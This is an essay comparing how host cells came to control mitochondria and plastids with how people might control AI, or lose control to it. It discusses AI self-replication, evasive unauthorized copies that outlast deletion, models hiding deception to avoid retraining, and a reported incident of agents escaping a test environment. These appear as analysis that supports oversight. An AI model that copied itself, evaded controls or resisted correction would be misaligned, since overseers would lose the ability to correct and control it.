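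Oborník compares the way bacteria became organelles to domestication. People first hunted animals, then kept the few species that tolerated captivity, and eventually the people and the animals needed each other. Domesticated species also became far more numerous than their wild relatives, and plastids have done something similar. Oborník cites rough estimates that eukaryotes carry out 60 to 80 percent of the world's photosynthetic carbon fixation, nearly all of it in plastids that descend from one cyanobacterium. He also asks whether the bacteria domesticated us, since for them a human body is an elaborate mobile incubator.

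The best evidence for deciding between these two versions is who controls reproduction. Farmers decide which cattle reproduce, and genes in the nucleus regulate when mitochondria and plastids divide and which damaged mitochondria the cell destroys. The organelles have some influence in return, as when an alga delays its own division until its plastid has begun to divide, but they encode almost none of the machinery involved. "Domestication" by the host therefore seems the most accurate of the three words for mitochondria and plastids. It describes who controls reproduction without requiring a comparison with a free life the organelles no longer have, although host cells did not plan the result as a breeder might.

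## AI in the position of the bacterium

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), describe AI as domesticated too, because people decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release. They mostly compare AI with dogs. Organelles might suit their argument better, because the cells that took control of mitochondria did so without intelligence. Those cells have also kept control, even though they can almost never live without mitochondria.

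An argument from organelles to AI could take several forms. This one is a reconstruction, meant to be as strong as the biology allows:

1. AI systems depend on people, who make the chips, supply the electricity and keep the computers running.
2. The bacteria that became mitochondria and plastids depended on their hosts. The hosts came to depend on them in return, yet the hosts' genes ended up controlling their reproduction.
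3. This required no goodwill from the bacteria and no planning by the hosts. It rested on five mechanisms: control of copying, essential functions held by the host, loss of the ability to live outside, shared reproductive fate, and removal of harmful variants.
4. People can establish the same mechanisms for AI, and can build any that do not arise by themselves.
5. With these in place, AI variants that harm people would mostly fail to spread, even if AI became far more capable and people could no longer do without it.
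6. People could therefore hold a dependent AI in an organelle's position.

The first premise is true today. The second is sound biology, although the record is missing bacteria that destroyed hosts they could not leave. Most of the doubt is about premises 4 and 5. No bacterium became more intelligent inside its host, so we can't tell from the biology whether these mechanisms would work on a partner that does.

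### Whether selection makes AI selfish

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He started from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive economy will meet all three. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish organisms, he expected the most selfish AI systems to outcompete the others, at people's expense.

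Boudry and Friederich answer that these conditions can hold whoever or whatever does the selecting. Dog breeding meets all of them, but people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds are meek as a result. In their view, Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will act on AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They also note that AI companies borrow each other's improvements and redesign their systems in large steps, which makes AI a poor example of Darwinian evolution.

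AI systems can be domesticated in this sense and still be dangerous. An army could select them for killing, much as people have bred fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become very dangerous if they "went feral", that is, if they reproduced without human supervision.

Hendrycks's argument has a gap, but control of reproduction at one level can leave selection free to act at another. The nucleus controls how mitochondria divide, yet selfish mitochondrial genomes still spread inside yeast and worms. Similarly, a company may control which AI model it releases while different sets of instructions for using that model compete with one another.

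*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes such a competition. Each population had 20 AI agents that used the same language model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 units of currency for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

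In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. They came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. One late prompt included the words "You are a silent calculator". Rewording alone doesn't explain the fall, because if anything, accuracy rose somewhat in populations where the researchers replaced agents at random.

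The agents did not know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. Accuracy fell because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. The researchers controlled all the copying, so this is a case of domestication, yet the market still produced a trait that nobody had selected for. Customers who checked the answers would presumably stop paying for them, so the result matters most where customers don't check.

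### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish two situations. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

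Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not find the comparison with domestic animals reassuring. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their reason is that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect the farmers' control over them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which may make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

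Boudry's reply in PNAS is a short version of his earlier essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). The essay also answers the objection that control is no longer centralized once anyone can copy and modify a model. Boudry compares this to crops and dogs, which thousands of people bred for different purposes without a central plan. He thinks such variety makes it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type. People who select AI to be addictive, or to attack others, are still breeders with their own aims.

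The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people set the programming tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He also observes that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control.

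In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong. They argued that as AI grows more complex, people will have to judge it by its outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They called for immediate regulation, citing the precautionary principle that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm.

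In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responded that animal breeders always worked from outward traits and until recently knew nothing about the underlying genetics. He also objected that the precautionary principle ignores the harm of going without a useful technology, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine because of a risk smaller than that of the disease.

Rare failures remain a problem despite the history of breeding. If an AI system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. At that rate, a million uses a day would produce 300 failures. Identical copies of an AI also share any hidden fault, whereas a breeder who misses a dangerous trait in one dog has only one dangerous dog. Chess programs are a weak precedent too, because skill at chess doesn't help a system get around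 security measures, but skill at programming can.

The two sides agree more than they appear to in the exchange. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, and he thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses rather than a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This last point is only weakly reassuring, because many such extinctions would have left no trace.

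### Control of copying

A mitochondrion cannot copy its DNA without enzymes that the nucleus encodes. AI has no such restriction by nature. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and anyone with access to the files can copy them. AI can therefore multiply without people having children or the company that made the model growing.

The reply to this difference is that people can build the restriction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published in PNAS in July, tried to make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems usable by regulators. They would check whether

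- a system can create new copies or instances of itself
- its prompts, memories or code carry over to later versions
- these can change, for instance through rewriting or further training
- rewards, market success or evasion of controls favour some versions over others
- it has access to outside resources such as cloud computers.

A system with all five properties could evolve. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of systems' descent, prevent systems from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves unsupervised, and give each variant a digital signature that the developer can revoke. If computers ran only signed variants, an unauthorized copy could not function, much as a mitochondrion cannot without imported proteins. But a computer whose owner ignored this rule would still run the copy.

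The nucleus controls the copying of mitochondria, and they cannot escape that control by finding a more permissive cell to run them. People might be able to control the copying of AI in a similar way, but they would have to build the controls and maintain them almost everywhere, because an AI might otherwise find a more permissive place to run.

### Functions that people hold

A copied AI still needs hardware to run on, so it depends on people to manufacture chips, generate power and repair equipment. Nobody had to design this dependence, which is the closest natural counterpart to the host's control over a mitochondrion.

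However, the chips and power an AI copy needs don't have to come from the people responsible for it. An AI that could run on anyone's computers would be more like *Wolbachia*, which needs a host but can move between host species, than like a mitochondrion.

A developer could tie a model to one host by keeping the weights on its own secure computers and deciding where the model runs. The developer has to build this protection, and loses it if it publishes the weights or someone steals them. A file of weights is closer to a complete genome, whereas a mitochondrion could not take the genes it needs with it, because nearly all of them are in the nucleus.

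The word "domestication" can obscure the difference between depending on people and being controlled by them. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) defines a population as domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside an environment people created. The definition leaves out control, partly because 76 to 83 percent of dogs live outside direct human control. House sparrows can therefore count as domestic even though nobody breeds them.

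Lord and colleagues intended their definition for organisms. If it were applied to software, any AI that needs data centres would be domesticated, including one that copied itself against its owners' wishes. The argument from organelles relies on Boudry and Friederich's sense of domestication, in which people control reproduction, and an AI's dependence on data centres doesn't guarantee that control.

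### The ability to live outside

AI has no close counterpart to the decay of unused genes in bacteria that live inside hosts. Computers copy files with very few errors, so copying a model does not erode its unused abilities. Further training can weaken a skill, but developers mostly train models to add skills. Some of these, such as writing software and working for long periods without help, would also help an AI operating outside its developer's control.

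An AI may also be able to recover lost abilities more easily than a mitochondrion can. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a suggestion by Müller and his co-authors that a language model could work out what it needs to replicate and survive, then find and add the code. Bacteria can similarly acquire useful genes from other lineages, but a mitochondrion has almost no chance of regaining the genes it lost.

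Developers can reply that they choose what to train and which tools to connect, so they could leave out dangerous abilities or keep them in separate systems. They would have to do this deliberately, and it could make AI less useful, since the same abilities make it useful. Müller and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between utility and controllability. The bacterium faced no comparable trade-off when it lost a gene for something its host already supplied.

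Current AI systems seem to be gaining the ability to copy themselves. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint that reports self-replication without explicit prompting, and a 2026 preprint in which models exploited security weaknesses to make unauthorized copies of themselves. Both are evidence that AI can carry out steps that once needed a person. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that neither result amounts to evolution. To evolve, the copies would have to keep finding computers to run on and pass on differences that affected how well they spread.

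A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident is a serious counterexample to the idea that developers fully control AI, but it is weaker evidence that AI has gone feral in the biological sense, because a system can escape without leaving descendants.

Even an AI that copied itself reliably would depend on people for chips and electricity. To operate without people, it would need to run factories and power stations, or control machines that could.

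### Shared reproductive fate

AI's survival and reproduction are not automatically tied to those of its hosts. Human mitochondria depend on people having children, but AI copies can multiply while the human population stays the same, and a model can outlast the company that trained it.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) proposes a way to bring about such a transition. Suppose people's AI devices affected how many children they raised, and parents copied the contents of their devices to their children's. Selection could then act on the person and the AI as a pair. According to the paper, this would require little more than a change in behaviour.

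It would also require people not to copy the software to anyone else. Otherwise, the software could spread horizontally, and a version that harmed its owners could still become common, as selfish endosymbionts can in Lynch and colleagues' theory. Strict inheritance within families would be hard to enforce because software is so easy to copy.

AI and people share a fate in a looser sense, because today's AI systems would lose power and stop if civilization collapsed. But selection can't act on a collapse that hasn't happened yet. In fruit flies, a faulty mitochondrial genome spread until it killed off most of the lines that carried it. An AI able to plan might avoid destroying what it depends on, but it would do so because of its foresight and goals, and mitochondria give us no evidence about either.

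### Removal of harmful variants

Cells destroy many damaged mitochondria, and AI developers withdraw or retrain models that behave badly. Boudry regards this as domestication. He points out that companies select against deception when they see signs of it, and cites a claim that competition has led them to improve alignment, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want.

This is a counterpart to the removal of mitochondria that developers have already built, and it has a similar weakness. The cell tests for voltage, so it misses harmful genomes in mitochondria that keep their voltage. Retraining against visible deception likewise favours both models that don't deceive and models whose deception the tests miss.

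Incomplete removal can make the remaining population harder to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 unauthorized AI copies are running. In each round, people delete 60 percent of them, and each survivor becomes two. The number of copies then changes by a factor of

2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8

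so it shrinks. But if 100 of the copies are harder to find and people delete only 40 percent of those, their factor is 1.2. The total falls for 12 rounds, to about 1,600, and the effort seems to be working. By then most of the remaining copies are the evasive kind, and the total starts to rise.

The example applies only if copies differ, pass on their differences and reproduce without permission. As long as a developer controls all the copying, it can stop making copies of a bad model instead of hunting for them. Removing bad copies is therefore much more reliable alongside control of copying than in place of it.

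### Foresight on both sides

Unlike a bacterium, which could not anticipate that its host would take control of its division, an AI might understand how people select AI systems and behave well in tests to avoid retraining. Boudry and Friederich find this objection nearly circular, because an AI would already need to be selfish to have a reason to hide its selfishness. They see no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations of AI without its designers noticing and selecting against it.

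This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, whose argument relies on selection to make AI selfish, but it gives less support to the argument from organelles. An AI that was never selected for selfishness might still acquire an unwanted goal during training and avoid correction in order to pursue it. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out such dangers, but set them aside because they are not Darwinian.

Boudry later argued that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human writing and have nothing to gain from misleading anyone. He may be right about what happens inside them, but if a model imitated a deceiver well enough to pass the tests, mechanisms that depend on testing would fail just as they would with a real deceiver.

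AI developers also have foresight, which no host cell had. In *Angomonas*, the host's means of dividing the bacterium had to work before the bacterium lost its own, but nobody planned that order. Developers can plan to have a method of control working before they train an ability that makes control necessary. However, foresight helps only if they act on it, and competition between companies can produce results that none of them intended, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge.

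### Generations and redesigns

The ancestors of mitochondria took roughly 400 million years to become organelles, which is about 150 billion generations if they divided once a day. AI is far too recent to have gone through anything similar.

AI does not have to wait for random mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing AI variants from two other processes. In what it calls Lamarckian evolution, later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, AI agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements. People can likewise add a safeguard to the next version of a model without breeding that safeguard in over many generations.

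Some changes in endosymbiosis were also fast, including those in Jeon's amoebae and the injected fungi. But neither host evolved anything like the control that nuclear genes have over mitochondria, so dependence may form much sooner than control.

Redesign could also make AI harder to control from one version to the next. Plants had many generations to evolve restorer genes that counter male sterility caused by mitochondria, but people might have only the time between two versions to notice that a safeguard no longer works and replace it.

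## Humans in the position of the bacterium

People, rather than AI, may end up like mitochondria. In this scenario, AI would come to run society much as the nucleus runs the cell, and people would remain essential but lose control.

The microbiologist and science fiction writer Joan Slonczewski raised this possibility in the 2013 essay *Mitochondrial Singularity*. The "singularity" is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes the human mind, and Slonczewski suggested it might already be under way. Mitochondria lost genes to the nucleus, and people have similarly handed memory over to writing, print and computers. Most people can no longer remember a seven-digit number long enough to dial it. Each time a machine takes over a task, people stop regarding that task as truly human. Slonczewski asked what essential thing people will still contribute to the machines.

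Slonczewski puts the number of former mitochondrial genes now in the nucleus at about 1,500. That is probably far too high, because most mitochondrial proteins did not come from the ancestral bacterium. This correction makes the comparison with machines closer, because a phone stores numbers by its own method instead of taking over a person's way of remembering them. The person's skill then fades because nothing depends on it, just as a bacterial gene decays once an imported protein does its job.

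The loss is less permanent in people, however. A mitochondrion that has lost a gene passes on the loss, whereas the children of people who can't remember phone numbers can still learn to remember them. Skills that take years of teaching are more vulnerable, because they can disappear when nobody is left to teach them.

### From inherited devices to a combined individual

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, Germany, has asked in several papers whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that natural selection acts on it. A eukaryotic cell is one, although it began as two organisms.

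*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) draws on ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make separate organisms reproduce together before they have evolved a way to do so themselves. In the paper's scenario, parents copy the contents of their AI devices for their children.

An experiment in the paper shows how this can work. Researchers mixed two versions of the same bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they kept communities at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both versions persisted. Neither version needed the other, but the researchers' rule made each one's survival depend on the other's.

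Rainey thinks a law could do the same for people and AI by requiring everyone to have a device and to pass its contents on to their children. Selection would then favor people and devices that worked well together, and people might come to depend on their devices so much that the law was no longer needed. He suggests that copying the contents from only one parent would probably work best, because mitochondria inherited from both parents can come into conflict. He also worries that states or religious groups could alter what parents pass on.

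The experiment supports the first step, that an outside rule can make selection act on a combination. Rainey relies on mathematical models for the later step, in which the combination no longer needs the rule. The slow pace of human reproduction is another difficulty. The 35 rounds took 70 days, but 35 human generations of 25 years would take almost 900 years. Companies replace AI models far more often than people have children, so selection would have little time to adapt people to any particular AI, even if personal records and settings survived the replacements.

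In a 2025 opinion piece in *PNAS*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagine a single AI system that extends across the world and works as a unit but does not reproduce (passage reprinted in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), AI could serve as the "informational hub" of a combined system, while people provided reproduction and energy. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in AI's influence on people's choice of partners, their careers and their access to education. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) describes people as possible subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

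Natural selection can't act on a single worldwide system, because there are no others for it to compete with. Bownds takes the piece to mean that competition between cultures could become competition between combinations of cultures and AI. Those combinations would provide the variation that selection needs, but Rainey's 2023 paper had already explained why human societies don't normally evolve as units. One society may replace another, as grey squirrels have replaced red ones in parts of Britain, but societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives.

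### Why creating AI might not protect people

AI did not begin as an independent organism, a fact Rainey (2026) addresses in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He calls a transition "autogenic" if a lineage produces a component that later becomes part of a new individual. Contagious cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish show that cells from an animal's own body can become a separate evolving lineage. These cancers harm their hosts, but Rainey argues that such a lineage could instead become part of its host's reproduction.

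He considers three ways in which AI might take part in such a transition:

- **AI that persists without reproducing.** Companies retrain and update it, and it may affect which people have more children. Rainey puts the 2025 scenario here and accepts that it does not produce a combined individual by itself.
- **AI that copies itself with variation.** People could form partnerships with these AI lineages, but the two might have conflicting interests and need ways to police each other.
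- **AI that parents pass on to their children.** Rainey considers this the clearest candidate, because the combination of person and AI would have its own line of descent.

In every known transition of this kind, the parts of the new individual lost much of their autonomy. Rainey argues that selection on a combination of people and AI would act regardless of where its parts came from, so having made AI "would confer no protection" on people. If AI were better placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information, people could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are.

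The argument is right that if such an individual formed, people would not be guaranteed control of it just because they had made AI. But endosymbiosis does not show that control goes to whichever partner handles more information. The nucleus gained many genes because cells could survive losing an organelle, and the host's control of all four known organelles follows partly from how "organelle" is defined.

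It is also unclear which partner would be the host. Nuclear genes control when mitochondria divide. At present, people make most of the decisions about copying AI, while AI makes few decisions about who has children. A dating app that affects whom people meet has some influence on human reproduction, but far less control than a nucleus has over the division of mitochondria.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's paper sets out how to recognize a transition but does not predict one. Researchers plan to discuss the subject at a workshop in Plön in November 2026.

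### Does any combination reproduce as a unit?

Rainey's conditions can be applied to combinations that exist now or that he and Hochberg have proposed:

| Combination | Do different versions compete? | Does it reproduce as a unit? | Do its offspring inherit both parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and a personal AI | Yes | No | Rarely, as when a child gets a parent's phone and its settings |
| A society and the AI it uses | Yes | No | No, because ideas and software also spread between societies |
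| A business and the AI that runs it | Yes | Not ordinarily | Perhaps the AI, but not the staff |
| All of humanity and one worldwide AI | No | No | No |

None of them meets all the conditions. A person and a personal AI may come closest, because people already reproduce and pass on their traits. But children would have to keep their parents' AI fairly consistently.

Suppose half of all families use AI version A and the other half use version B, and families with A raise 10 percent more children. If every child keeps the family's version, A's share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent in one generation. But suppose some children choose from the products on sale instead, and 40 percent of them choose A. If more than about 19 percent of all children choose for themselves, A's share falls below 50 percent, because its losses in the market outweigh its gain from larger families.

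A business could meet the conditions differently. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't usually produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if it held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods. Someone could copy that AI to a new site, where it would recruit staff and build a similar company. Competition would favor companies that copied themselves well, and those companies would probably keep the people who complied with the AI's decisions.

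The new company's AI would descend from the old company's AI, but the staff would come from the general population. The staff would therefore be more like the bacteria in bean roots, which each seedling picks up from the soil, than like mitochondria. They might have very little freedom at work, but they would not be in a mitochondrion's position as long as they could leave and support themselves elsewhere.

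### Losing control without a new individual

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that people and AI can become much more closely integrated without forming a new unit of selection. Shi describes five levels of integration. At the lowest, a person can stop using an AI tool without reorganizing how they think. At the highest, the person and the AI jointly maintain memories of events. Either can revise these memories, which guide the person in many kinds of task. Shi considers that level "not established". Even a navigation system that someone can't do without may remain an external aid.

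People could therefore lose control to AI without becoming part of a combined organism. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2025, calling the process gradual disempowerment. They argued that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people to take part. If AI can take over people's roles, these institutions have less reason to respond to people, and people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power.

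People whom nobody needed would be in a worse position than mitochondria. A mitochondrion has little control over its own reproduction, but most cells still need it, so they maintain it. Such people would be closer to the mitochondria that the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost after bacterial genes took over the mitochondria's last essential job. The comparison has limits, because people can vote, own property and make laws that protect those who do no work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these protections may weaken too.

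*Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes how control might pass to AI. Theorists have long expected a powerful AI with a fixed goal to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Estep points out that AI companies already do this on behalf of their models by guarding them against theft, improving them, and buying chips and electricity for them. As companies delegate more of this work to the models themselves, decisions could pass to AI without anyone intending it. He compares this to a car whose self-driving system learns from a human driver until the driver's controls no longer work.

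His main evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic, which reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If that figure is right, Anthropic has delegated coding to Claude very quickly. It is weaker evidence that people have lost control, because engineers still direct and review the work. They would lose much of their control if they began approving code they could no longer assess, but the share of code Claude writes does not show whether this has happened.

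Depending on a partner doesn't necessarily mean being controlled by it. Animal cells depend on mitochondria for most of their ATP but still regulate mitochondrial division, because they kept the means to do so when they gave up other ways of making energy. People, however, are delegating decisions as well as labour to AI, including some decisions about how to develop AI. This makes gradual disempowerment plausible largely independently of the comparison with organelles.

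### The case for merging

In a hopeful version of the comparison, people merging with AI is the only stable outcome that leaves people with real influence. Open conflict would end when one side won. If people tried to keep AI as an isolated adviser or an obedient tool, organizations that gave their AI more freedom would outcompete the others. An AI that ruled alone would have no lasting reason to keep people. On this view, the remaining possibility is for people and AI to depend on each other, as mitochondria and their hosts do.

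People would have to build that dependence deliberately. For example, developers might require an AI to get approval from several human-supervised systems before it could move money or operate weapons. They might also design it to work well only with regular human feedback.

Mitochondria give this argument less support than it needs. Organisms can have lasting relationships without merging. Fig trees and their wasps still reproduce separately, and the Rickettsiales have lived inside cells for a very long time without becoming organelles. Mitochondria and the nucleus also do not have equal control over the cell. The merged cell has been extremely stable, but the bacterium is no longer a separate organism.

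The argument also has a problem that does not depend on biology. If competition pushes organizations to give a tool-like AI more freedom, it should also push them to remove the need for human approval, because an AI that did not have to wait for several people could often act faster. The mutual dependence would last only if a rule applied to all the competitors or if people contributed something that only they could. Human approval could still be a useful safeguard, but it would have to be enforced, just as restrictions on a tool would.

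Estep also favors merging with AI, as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. He argues that the merger has already begun, because companies train language models on human writing and the models absorb human concepts and values. He recommends studying further ways to merge, and suggests combining the major AI systems into one to end competition between them.

The origin of mitochondria is a reason for caution about this kind of merger. The bacterium lost its independence, although some of its genes survived and spread throughout eukaryotic life. Human ideas could likewise survive in AI while living people had little control over their own lives. Estep himself says that a merged being need not resemble a biological human. Whether the existence of such a being would count as human survival depends on what people want to preserve.

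Combining all AI systems into one might prevent destructive competition. But it would also remove rival systems that people could use to detect or limit its failures. A fault in the combined system could then affect everyone who relied on it.

### Responsibility for the result

In *Engineering and Responsibility*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson objects to this whole approach of applying biological metaphors to systems that people engineer, because the power to engineer something brings a different kind of responsibility from the one people have towards true evolution. She considers even AI's effects on human genes more like engineering than evolution, since people are conscious of what they are doing. She asks readers to look at what the British and American governments have done to their own capacity to govern, and to consider how far people have enabled this with AI.

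Her objection applies well to some of the language in this debate. In a statement published by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Hochberg called a transition between people and AI "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" from an evolutionary perspective. He noted that in earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable organisms. That is true of the eukaryotic cell, but it gives people no reason to accept the same loss, and it does not excuse a company that chooses to design an AI to make its users dependent.

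The best reply to Bryson is that selection can produce results nobody intended, even when people designed every part of the system. Doctors don't intend to breed resistant bacteria when they prescribe antibiotics. Knowing how resistance evolves makes them more responsible for prescribing carefully, because they can foresee the harm. Similarly, an evolutionary account of AI could help companies and governments foresee the effects of competition before they become hard to reverse.

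Rainey and Hochberg expect the outcome to depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology. Rainey's first scenario includes a rule that children must inherit their parents' AI. That rule would be a law, and the people who passed it would be responsible for what followed.
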